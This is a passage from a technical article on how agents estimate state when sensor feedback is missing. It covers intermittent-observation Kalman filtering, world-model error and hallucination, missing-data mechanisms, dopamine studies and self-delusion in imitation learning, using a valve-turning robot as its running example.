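An engineer can also fill in a missing measurement with a prediction and then cancel the prediction's influence. *A Generalized Converted Measurement Kalman Filter*, a US Navy report by Bordonaro, Luginbuhl and Walsh (2025), describes a target-tracking filter that needs a full set of measurements even when the sensors supply only some of them. The filter fills the gaps with predicted measurements and then sets the corresponding entries of the precision matrix to zero, which they call information zeroing. Zero precision means infinite variance, as with the dummy reading that Sinopoli and colleagues used. In simulations, the filter had lower squared error and lost fewer targets than two standard alternatives. Bordonaro and colleagues describe the substitutes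 as "largely" uninformative, since the cancellation relies on approximations.

### How often readings must arrive

A real link usually delivers some readings and drops others. Sinopoli and colleagues modeled this by giving each reading the same independent chance of arriving. They found that for an unstable system, in which errors grow by themselves, the expected error variance grows without bound if the arrival rate is below a critical value. If a single number describes the state and grows by a factor of a at each step, the critical rate is 1 − 1/a². For the pressure example this is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.31, so the robot needs to receive more than about 31% of its readings to keep the expected variance finite.

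Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a simple proof. Let r be the arrival rate. The chance that exactly j readings have gone missing since the last one arrived is r(1 − r)^j, and the variance after such a gap grows roughly like a^(2j). To find the expected variance, we multiply the two and sum over all j. Each term is about a²(1 − r) times the one before it, so the sum is finite only if this factor is less than 1. In the pressure example, the factor is 0.72 when half the readings arrive and 1.15 when a fifth do.

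In a stable system, errors shrink by themselves and there is no threshold. For example, if the deviation shrank to 0.8 of its size each minute, the variance would never exceed about 2.8, even if the sensor were permanently broken.

Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a critical arrival rate of 0.36, and a small increase in the rate across that threshold cut the estimation error by about three orders of magnitude. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the error variance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival rate above zero. Below the threshold that distribution has an infinite mean, but this doesn't mean the agent's estimate is usually poor.

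Suppose a quarter of the pressure readings arrive, which is below the critical rate. About 58 per cent of the time, the robot will have had a reading in the current minute or the previous two, so its variance will be at most 4.51. About 0.3 per cent of the time, it will have gone 20 minutes or more without a reading, and its variance will exceed 4,000. These rare long gaps make the average variance infinite.

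The threshold therefore depends on how heavily we weight large errors. Censi showed that averaging the absolute error instead of the squared error lowers the critical rate to 1 − 1/|a|, or about 0.17 in the example. Some other ways of averaging give no threshold. Censi doesn't argue that any one rate marks a real change in the system's behaviour. The squared-error threshold is a sensible guide when a single very large error would be disastrous, but it exaggerates the problem for an agent that only needs to be roughly right most of the time.

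Most agents have to track more than one number, and an unstable system of this kind usually has the critical rate 1 − 1/α², where α is the growth factor of the fastest-growing part of the state. Mo and Sinopoli proved this for a broad class of systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010), and showed that the rate doesn't depend on how noisy the sensor is. They also found exceptions. For example, if one quantity doubles at each step, another doubles and changes sign, and a single sensor measures their sum, the formula gives a critical rate of 3/4, but the true rate is 15/16.

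The reason is that readings from even-numbered steps reveal only the sum of the two original quantities, while readings from odd-numbered steps reveal only the difference. The agent needs both, so losing a long run of even readings is enough to leave it ignorant, however many odd readings arrive. Park and Sahai (2013), in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, found that for systems that change continuously in time, taking readings at slightly irregular moments breaks the repeating pattern and almost surely restores the simple formula.

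### When the forward model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2. Suppose the robot has learned 1.1 instead, and the deviation starts at 10. After one minute, the true deviation averages 12 and the robot predicts 11. After four minutes without a reading, the true average is 20.7 and the prediction is 14.6, so the error has grown from 1 to about 6. The robot also underestimates its variance, at 7.6 instead of 11.8, because it applies the wrong factor there too. The Kalman equations do not account for error in the factor.

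Researchers call this growth compounding error. A learned world model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so errors carry forward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough limit. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and one step can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor of L, the error after H steps is of the order of εL^H/(L − 1). With L = 1.2, the worst case is about 5ε after 4 steps and 187ε after 20. If L is less than 1, later steps shrink earlier errors and the total error stays bounded.

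Some models drift much faster than others. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models. MoSim's short-term predictions were fairly accurate, but its error grew exponentially with the number of steps. It computes each state from the preceding one alone, which may give it little chance to correct earlier errors. The errors of the other three grew less. On a task with a spinning object, error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

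The rough limit assumes ε is the same everywhere, but a learned model is usually most accurate in situations like those in its training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that small mistakes about speed or the timing of a contact can carry a predicted sequence away from those situations and eventually into physically impossible ones. Choosing unfamiliar actions can have the same effect. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tested models trained on random actions. Without a layer that keeps their internal values in range, the models stayed stable when they predicted the outcomes of more random actions, but their errors exploded when they predicted the outcomes of a more skilled agent's actions.

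The term "compounding error" also doesn't specify what the model gets wrong. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) uses driving and trajectory-prediction benchmarks to distinguish motion that a model can describe through position, speed and acceleration from motion that depends on mass, friction or contact. For example, a model might predict a robot's wrist movement very well but fail to predict whether a stiff valve will turn.

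Long imagined sequences can be useful. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 recorded actions through several models. In several cases, one model began to deviate substantially from what had happened at around step 50, while models whose training included predicting from their own predictions stayed closer. Robot policies also improved as the imagined sequences became longer, within the range tested.

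An agent that can't check its predictions could try to estimate how wrong they are. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) separates uncertainty due to randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the model itself. The variance P in the pressure example covers only the randomness. A common way to estimate uncertainty about the model is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. If the predictions differ widely, the agent is probably outside the training data. But the models usually learn from the same records, so they may share a mistake even when their predictions match. For example, five models trained without data on stiff valves may all predict that a stiff valve will open.

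*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* measured how well uncertainty estimates track a model's actual error. The rank correlation was below 0.6 in 5 of 18 set-ups, but a fixed cut-off still reliably identified the regions with severe errors. Uncertainty estimates may therefore be more useful for deciding when to stop trusting a model than for deciding exactly how far to trust it.

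Planning can make the errors worse, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted results and so tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. If its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. *WoVR* (2026) found that long imagined sequences used in training could end in false signs of success, which then train a policy to pursue outcomes that would not happen. It therefore starts the imagined sequences close to the decisive moments of a task, so that fewer errors build up beforehand.

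### The hallucination study

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, June 2026) examines where such failures occur. It defines a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but has diverged from reality. Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games, with a record of every action and reward. They then trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10.

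Hansen and Wang found three kinds of hallucination. The model could misrepresent the scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of one from its training data. It could ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the agent did. An imagined sequence could also drift into an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

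Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs. The first converts a predicted state into an image and back, and measures how much the state changes. The second measures how much a prediction shifts during the last stages of its computation. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. Busy scenes raise all three, so they divided each by the usual amount of motion in the task. An agent could compute all three while its readings are missing, because none requires the true outcome.

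On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each warning sign had a rank correlation with prediction quality of about 0.80 in absolute value. Hansen and Wang also tested whether the signs could identify the tasks on which the model failed, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The signs scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. Motion in the scene alone scored 0.80 for ignored actions and 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the signs added almost nothing for diverging scenes.

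Hansen and Wang conclude that models hallucinate mainly where they have seen too few examples. Their maps of four tasks support this, with hallucinations concentrated in rarely visited states. But the amount of video per task predicted failure barely better than guessing, so variety within a task seems to matter more than quantity. Giving every task equal weight in further training improved predictions by a modest 0.88 decibels.

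New data made a much larger difference. On the 10 unseen tasks, the original model's predictions had roughly 17 times the squared error of repeating the last real frame (about 12 decibels worse). Hansen and Wang then trained the model further on 50 recordings per task, collected in several ways. In the curiosity method, the agent sought out situations where the first warning sign was high. The table compares the results, including an agent's score when it used the model to plan. Random actions without any model scored 0.118.

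| Source of the new recordings | Prediction quality compared with repeating the last frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (tasks weighted equally) | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert agent | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Curiosity gave about 90 per cent of the score that expert or human recordings did. Recordings of inaction or random actions made the predictions far more accurate but the planning worse. Accurately predicting the next few frames evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions, perhaps because those recordings rarely reach the states that matter for the task. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

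Hansen and Wang tested one model on simulated tasks and leave open whether the results hold for much larger models or for real robots with noisy, incomplete sensors. Their warning signs also respond to situations that are unfamiliar to the model, so they may miss a familiar situation that has changed. If the valve has stiffened since training but looks the same, the robot's model may make a confident and stable prediction that it will open, and all three signs could stay low. To allow for this, the robot would need an estimate of how quickly valves tend to change, and should rely on its model less the longer it goes without a reading.

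## When does missing feedback itself carry information?

If a reading goes missing by chance, its absence is no evidence about the valve. But suppose the flow sensor shares a power supply with the robot's wrist motor. When the valve sticks, the motor strains and draws so much current that the sensor often switches off. A missing reading is then a sign that the valve is still shut. If the robot just keeps its prediction, as a Kalman filter does when a measurement is missing, it will be too confident that the turn worked.

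### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a missing value depends on, a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Data are missing completely at random if that chance doesn't depend on the data, as when a radio link drops one message in ten whether the valve is open or shut.

Data are missing at random if, given what the agent has observed, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the missing values. Suppose the robot has a thermometer that always works, and that on hot days valves stick more often and the radio link drops more messages. Over a year, missing readings will tend to coincide with stuck valves. But the robot measures the heat and has already lowered its confidence that the valve worked, so a missing reading gives it no further evidence that the valve stuck.

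Data are missing not at random if the chance that they are missing still depends on their values after the agent accounts for everything it observed. Examples include the shared power supply and an operator who passes on only good news. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) distinguishes self-masking, where a value directly causes its own absence, from mediated self-masking, where it does so through another variable. A sensor that sends nothing when the flow is very low is an example of direct self-masking. The shared power supply is an example of mediated self-masking because the stuck valve acts through the motor's current.

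*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that the phrase has two meanings. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of missing values that occurred, whereas many later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed over a data set in which a variable's value affected its chance of being missing, but no values happened to be missing. Heitjan counted the data as missing at random and Diggle did not.

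### When the agent can ignore the mechanism

After a missing reading, Bayes' rule gives

new b(s) ∝ P(⊥ | s, a) × b(s)

where b(s) is the belief after the prediction step and P(⊥ | s, a) is the chance of getting no reading in state s after action a. If this chance is the same in every state the agent considers possible, it cancels when the agent rescales its beliefs to sum to one. The agent can then ignore the missingness mechanism.

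An agent learning a general quantity, such as how often turns succeed, can ignore missing feedback only if a second condition holds. Rubin showed that a Bayesian can ignore what causes values to go missing if they are missing at random and the rate at which they go missing is "distinct" from the quantity being learned. Roughly, this means that knowing one would give no information about the other. Suppose badly maintained buildings tend to have both stiff valves and poor radio links. Even if each message is lost for reasons unrelated to that turn, a high rate of lost messages is evidence of poor maintenance, and so of a lower success rate. The two rates are not distinct, so the robot should learn about the success rate from how often its readings go missing.

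A single action can affect both the outcome and the sensor. Suppose a robot's hard turn opens a valve 90 per cent of the time but jolts the sensor, so that half the readings never arrive. A gentle turn opens it 60 per cent of the time and loses only 10 per cent of readings. If the robot makes both turns equally often, the valve opens in 85 per cent of the turns without a reading and 71 per cent of the turns with one. For an observer who doesn't know which turn the robot made, a missing reading is therefore evidence that the valve opened. The robot knows which turn it made from its efference copy. After a hard turn that gives no reading, its belief that the valve opened should stay at 90 per cent, because the jolt is the same whether or not the valve opens.

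Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, use this cancellation in a learning method for simulated control tasks. Their method allows the chance of a missing reading to depend on the action and on the readings that did arrive, but not on the hidden state. The same reasoning applies to medical records. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives an example in which some treated patients never report their outcome, and somebody has accidentally deleted a few records of who received the treatment. An analyst can still recover the joint distribution of treatment and outcome without bias, because whether a patient reports the outcome depends on the treatment and not on the outcome itself.

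Even when a robot knows which action it took, silence tells it something about the outcome if the outcome affects the sensor. With the shared power supply, a turn cuts the power only when the valve sticks. Suppose turns work nine times in ten, and the sensor stays silent after 5 per cent of successes and 60 per cent of failures. In 1,000 turns we would expect 900 successes, 45 of them silent, and 100 failures, 60 of them silent. Only 45 of the 105 silent turns worked, so a robot that accounts for this mechanism should lower its probability of success from 0.9 to about 0.43 when the sensor is silent.

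The update depends only on the ratio of the two silence rates. Silence is 12 times as likely after a failure, so the odds of success fall from 9:1 to 9:12. With the rates swapped, as might happen if water from an open valve shorted the sensor, the probability of success would rise from 0.9 to 0.99. If the sensor stayed silent after 60 per cent of turns regardless of the outcome, the probability would stay at 0.9.

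### Learning the mechanism from a log

To make this calculation, the robot has to know the two silence rates. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, examine when an agent can learn such rates from a log of actions and observations. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to earn reward. A missingness-MDP adds missing observations and has eight parts:

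(S, A, T, b₀, ρ, Z, M, γ)

S is the set of states, each made up of features such as temperature and flow. A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state, b₀ is the initial belief, ρ is the reward, and γ discounts later rewards. Z is the set of possible observations, and M, the missingness function, gives the probability of each observation in each state. For each feature, an observation contains either the true value or ⊥, so readings can be missing but not wrong. M does not take the action as a separate input, but the state can include the last action, so the model also covers actions that affect the sensor.

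Wendland and colleagues prove that if the data are missing at random, an agent can update its beliefs without knowing M, but it still needs M to plan. For example, a doctor deciding whether to order a test should know how often the test fails to give a result, even if a failure is no evidence about the patient.

An agent can easily learn the simplest mechanisms by counting. If readings go missing completely at random, it counts how often each pattern of missing features occurs. If the chance of a reading going missing depends only on features that are always observed, such as the temperature, it keeps a separate count for each of their values. It can also learn some mechanisms in which the chance depends on features that are themselves sometimes missing. This requires that no feature affects its own chance of going missing, that features go missing independently of one another, and that each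 feature has some chance of being observed in every state.

With enough data, the estimate of M will probably be close to the truth, and so will the value of the resulting plan be close to the best possible. To estimate a single rate to within ε with probability at least δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/(1 − δ)) / (2ε²)

relevant observations. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, n is 738. The guarantee for a whole plan needs far more data, and it also needs a known lower bound on the smallest probability in M. The log has to come from behaviour that could reach every reachable state, and the agent must already know T. That last requirement is a serious limitation for the valve robot, which has to learn its forward model from the same incomplete log.

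Wendland and colleagues tested their algorithms in two simulations. In one, a doctor treats an infection and can wait, give antibiotics or pay for a test of its severity, which may return no result. In the other, a predator chases prey across a grid and sometimes loses sight of it. They generated logs of 10 to 10 million observations by taking random actions, estimated M from these logs, and passed the estimate to a standard planning program.

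When an algorithm made the right assumption about the mechanism, its estimate approached the true M and its plan approached the best possible one. When the prey vanished completely at random, 100 observations were enough. Allowing for a more complicated mechanism than the real one also worked but could require much more data. A false assumption left large errors no matter how long the log was. For example, one algorithm assumed that features go missing independently, but the prey's two coordinates always vanished together.

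Two methods that learned through simulated trial and error did much worse, although both found the best plan when nothing was missing. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithms because they were given T from the start.

### When silence depends on the unseen value

In one version of the hospital simulation, the severity of the infection affected whether the test for it gave a result. The estimated M still produced a plan close to the best one, but this gives little indication of when such errors will be harmless, because the true mechanism can't be identified from the log. In the valve example, the robot's log would contain about 855 readings of flow, 40 of no flow and 105 missing readings after 1,000 turns, and every row of the table predicts those same numbers.

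| Explanation | Turns that work | Silent after success | Silent after failure | Probability of success after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All silent turns worked | 96% | 10.9% | 0% | 1 |
| Silence is unrelated to the outcome | 95.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.955 |
| Stuck valves often cut the power | 90% | 5% | 60% | 0.43 |
| All silent turns failed | 85.5% | 0% | 72.4% | 0 |

A longer log would not help, because all four explanations would still fit it equally well. *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that when a value affects its own chance of being missing, data cannot identify the full distribution without further assumptions. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that the conditions defining the first two kinds of missing data are not visible in the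 data. An engineer usually has to justify these conditions from knowledge of the equipment, for example from a wiring diagram.

If the robot already knew that 90 per cent of turns work, only the third row would fit the log. If it knew the silence rates, it could work out the success rate. But it can't learn both the forward model and the missingness mechanism from this log. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating an analysis under many plausible mechanisms when no single one is convincing. For the valve, this would at least show the robot that its belief after silence could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

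### Mice waiting for a reward

Animals also seem to infer a hidden cause when something fails to arrive. Midbrain dopamine neurons signal roughly how much a reward exceeds or falls short of what the animal expected. In *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017) recorded these neurons in mice during two tasks. In both, an odour predicted a reward after a variable delay. The reward always came in one task, but on only 90 per cent of trials in the other.

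The mouse's dopamine response to a reward shrank with delay when the reward always came, but grew with delay when the reward might never come. The researchers explain this by the mouse's belief about which kind of trial it is in. A longer wait means that a certain reward must be close, but when the reward is uncertain, the wait is also evidence that none is coming.

The calculation resembles the one for the valve. When the mouse smells the odour, the probability of a reward is 0.9. If none has come by the time nine-tenths of rewards would have arrived, the probability has fallen to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or 0.47. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, describe a model that multiplies the value of each possible state by the animal's belief in it. If we ignore the exact timing and give the reward a value of 10, the mouse expects about 9 at first and 4.7 later, so a late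 reward exceeds the mouse's expectation by 5.3 instead of 1.

Mice might judge long intervals less precisely, which would also make late rewards more surprising. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) repeated the experiment in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, using delays of 1.2 to 2.8 seconds and adding a second odour whose reward, if it came, always took 2.8 seconds. A reward at 2.8 seconds produced a smaller response after this odour than after the one with a variable delay, so the length of the wait can't be the whole explanation.

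They also used a drug to suppress part of the prefrontal cortex. This eliminated the growing response to late rewards in the 90 per cent task but did not change the pattern in the other task. The region therefore seems to contribute to inferring the hidden state rather than to timing in general. The evidence comes from only four mice per task, and the difference between drug and control sessions in the 90 per cent task was modest (p = 0.038).

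The absence of a reward can have different effects in different circumstances. Starkweather and Uchida describe how dopamine neurons pause when an expected reward doesn't arrive on time. In a 1998 experiment, Hollerman and Schultz gave monkeys the reward early, and the neurons didn't pause at the usual reward time, although no reward arrived then. The monkeys had apparently inferred that the trial was over.

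In these experiments, the reward didn't depend on the animal's actions. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* extends the finding to mice choosing between two options while a hidden state switched at random. Models that updated beliefs by Bayes' rule matched the choices and the dopamine release better than the alternatives. Some researchers have challenged the prediction-error account itself. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) varied how well a cue predicted reward. A commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), argues that their results support prediction errors based on belief states.

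### Adding a second check

A second measurement can show which explanation of the valve log is right. Nabi and colleagues discuss work by Luo and Geng showing that, for outcomes with two possible values, a baseline or follow-up measurement can make some self-masking mechanisms learnable. A person could check the pipe after a random sample of silent turns. If the valve was open in 15 of 35 inspections, the robot would estimate the probability of success after silence at 0.43. By the formula above, 82 inspections would put the estimate within 15 percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, enough to distinguish 0.43 from 0.9.

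The check has to work when the sensor fails. A second flow sensor on the same power supply would switch off along with the first, so the log would still lack the outcomes of those turns.

A check also helps with the current turn. Suppose the robot must report whether the valve is open, and the penalty for a wrong report is 100 units. After silence, its best report is "shut", with an expected penalty of 42.9. The value of a check is the amount by which it reduces this expected penalty.

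| Check after silence | Chance of a wrong report | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 0 |
| Pressure gauge that is right 90% of the time | 10% | 32.9 |
| Finding out whether the sensor lost power | 4.8% | 38.1 |
| Looking at the valve | 0% | 42.9 |

The second row assumes that the gauge's errors are unrelated to the sensor's. The third assumes that radio interference silences 5 per cent of turns whatever the outcome, and that power loss silences a further 55 per cent of failed turns. If the sensor kept its power, the silence came from interference and the robot's belief returns to 0.9. If it lost power, the valve is stuck. In this example, checking the sensor is nearly as useful as looking at the valve, and may be much easier.

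Silence follows 10.5 per cent of turns, so being able to have someone check the valve is worth about 4.5 units per turn, before the cost of looking. A robot that ignores the mechanism will undervalue the check. It would refuse to pay 20 units for a look after silence because it estimates that reporting "open" has only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is 57 per cent.

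## Can an agent count its own actions or predictions as evidence?

When the flow reading is missing, the robot still has a record of what it did and what it expected to happen. If it counted the expectation as a reading, it would become too confident in the estimate it already had. Counting the action as evidence can be worse, because it can give the robot a confident belief that it didn't have before.

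### Imitating an expert who knows more

Suppose half the valves in a building open clockwise and half anticlockwise, and they all look the same. A human operator looks up each valve's type on a maintenance sheet and turns it the right way 90 per cent of the time. A robot learns from a log of the operator's turns, which doesn't include the sheet. Anyone who sees the operator turn a valve clockwise can infer with probability 0.9 that it opens clockwise. Seeing the operator turn the same valve clockwise again raises this to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

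Now the robot faces a valve alone. It has no sheet, so its model of the operator gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and it happens to pick clockwise. If it updates as though the operator had made the turn, its belief that the valve opens clockwise rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second clockwise turn raises it to 0.99, even though the robot has observed nothing. The first turn also raises the probability that it will turn clockwise again from 0.5 to 0.82, so the mistake reinforces itself. If no readings ever arrive, the robot will become almost certain about every valve and be wrong about half of them.

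*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. It covers sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Such a model can learn to predict an expert's actions and then act by sampling from its own predictions. But the expert's actions had a cause the model can't see. The type of valve influences both the operator's turn and the flow that follows, so the operator's turn is a clue to the type, but the robot's random turn gives no information about it.

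The solution is to treat the robot's own action as an intervention, an event it set itself. Let θ be the type of valve, a the turn and o the reading. Conditioning on the turn gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

whereas intervening gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the robot chose turn a without knowing the valve type θ. The robot's update on θ therefore omits P(a | θ), the probability that an operator facing that type of valve would make that turn. The update still includes the reading, so the robot can learn about the valve from what the turn does, but not from having chosen it.

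Suppose that a turn in the right direction produces a flow reading 80 per cent of the time, that a turn in the wrong direction produces one 20 per cent of the time, and that readings go missing by chance. The table shows how strongly the robot believes, after one clockwise turn, that the valve opens clockwise.

| What the sensor reports | Turn counted as evidence | Turn treated as an intervention |
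|---|---|---|
| Nothing (⊥) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Flow | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| No flow | 0.69 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the robot has turned the valve clockwise and seen no flow. It should suspect that the valve opens the other way, but the deluded robot is more confident that the valve opens clockwise than it was before touching it.

Ortega and colleagues show the same effect with a simulated choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. In three runs of 20 rounds, the imitator that conditioned on its own choices settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines early on and favoured the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the effect,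 but the arithmetic explains it. When the first imitator chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine, rather than any given other, is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay divides those odds by 3, so they still double each time the chosen machine fails to pay.

### When the problem disappears

If the robot can read the maintenance sheet, it knows the type of valve before turning it, so conditioning on its action and intervening on it give the same answer. In general, self-delusion needs a hidden common cause, something that influenced both the expert's actions and their results and that the imitator can't observe. The problem is small when observations reveal the hidden cause almost completely, for example if each valve has a slightly faded arrow, and most serious when observations are ambiguous or missing.

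The agent has to know whether its action caused the fact it is reasoning about. If the robot had chosen the valve's type and then fitted the valve itself, that choice should settle its belief about the type. The logs can look identical when the valve was already fitted and the robot only acted on a belief about its type.

Control engineers usually avoid the problem without thinking about it, because they treat the action as an input that someone sets, as does the forward model p(s′|s, a). But if the robot learns its forward model from the operator's log, and the log omits the valve type, the predictions will still be wrong. In the log, flow follows 74 per cent of turns in either direction, but it will follow only 50 per cent when the robot picks a direction at random.

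*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader with private information who always buys before a rise and sells before a fall. A model trained on the trades, but not the information, learns that every trade makes a profit. When the model chooses its own trades, it expects all of them to make a profit, but only half do. Another example in the paper is a language model that guesses "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. The guess is now part of the text the model is continuing. People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model may treat its guess as established and build on it.

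### Training a model to discount its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The agent predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden task, then reveals what they would have done, and the training program scores the agent on the probability it gave to the expert's action. In the valve example, the operator's answer is unrelated to the direction the robot has just picked at random, so the robot gradually learns that its own clockwise turn is not evidence of what the operator would do next.

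This requires an expert who knows the task and can respond to whatever situation the agent gets into. A log can't replace the expert, because if the robot turns clockwise where the log has an anticlockwise turn, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a log that begins with a clockwise turn doesn't help, since it probably comes from a different type of valve. More logs would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues left open how to train such an agent from recordings alone, and suggested that it would need assumptions about what the hidden causes might be.

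Douglas and colleagues show that an agent does not need the expert if it can act and see the results. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes removes the delusion in the limit, and demonstrate the improvement with small models playing simple games. In the robot's own log, flow would follow half its turns, and its forecast would fall from 74 to 50 per cent. But this depends on feedback. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data with nothing to check it against, retraining will only confirm the model's delusions.

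An agent can also wrongly treat its own action as evidence about what kind of agent it is. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model trained on these players and told to play like a winner will begin with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would win more often if it always began with a diamond, because it always follows a first diamond with two more. It starts with a diamond less often because most of the random players who did so later chose a heart and lost. Retraining the model on its own games corrects this too, and by their formula each retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

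The closest recent test on large language models is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025). The researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured whether the model added the next number correctly to the preceding total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected.

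Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors. This resembles the card game, with the model treating past mistakes as evidence of a careless writer. It differs somewhat from Ortega and colleagues' problem, because the model had every number it needed and no expert knew more. The experiment also didn't test counterfactual teaching. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that performance broke down on the running total but held up in its own test, where a model only had to add 1 to a written counter each turn.

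### Comparing an action with doing nothing

An agent that can learn only from the effects of its actions must be able to tell which changes it caused. It could do this by subtracting the predicted reafference from what it senses, but Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, point out that the agent only senses reafference and exafference mixed together, so it isn't clear how its forward model could learn to predict the reafference alone. They cite a two-legged robot that learned its forward model on flat ground. The model treated the pull of gravity as an effect of the robot's own steps, so the robot would fall over on Mars.

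Their solution is to include a null action, written ∅, in which the agent does nothing. The part of a change that the agent caused is

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

where x is the current observation and X′(a) is the next observation if the agent takes action a. Suppose a pump is warming up and would raise the flow by 1 litre per minute over the next minute if the robot did nothing. The robot turns the valve and the flow rises by 6. The robot caused 5 of that and the pump caused 1. A single neural network learns to predict the total change for every action, including ∅, and the agent subtracts one prediction from the other.

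Wilkins and Stathis tested this in three simulations. In the first, an agent pushed a cart to balance a pole on it, and the method correctly attributed gravity to the outside world. The second was the arcade game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent saw only images but still separated the chicken's movement from the cars'. In the third, the agent looked around a three-dimensional scene from a platform that rotated at random. When the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, the two rotations largely cancelled out in what the agent saw. The method still recovered both rotations, although the researchers had made this easier by using the platform's colour to show which way it would turn next.

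A hidden common cause can also mislead this method. Suppose the robot usually turns the valve when an operator radios that the pump is starting, and the radio message is not part of x. The robot's records of doing nothing will then come mostly from times when the pump was off, so it will attribute flow caused by the pump to its own turning of the valve. Wilkins and Stathis rule this out by assuming that the agent acts only on what it currently observes. A robot that can't guarantee this could choose some of its actions at random, so that nothing hidden influences both the turn and the flow.

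Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether doing nothing is a neutral baseline. Earlier researchers had objected that inaction has effects too, and Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment. This reply works well for a chicken at the side of a road, but it is less natural for a robot holding open a spring-loaded valve, where the null action could mean keeping still or letting go. Their experiments also cover only an action's effect on the next observation. An agent whose feedback arrives late would need to compare whole sequences of actions, which they leave for future work.

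### Storing the outcome one expected

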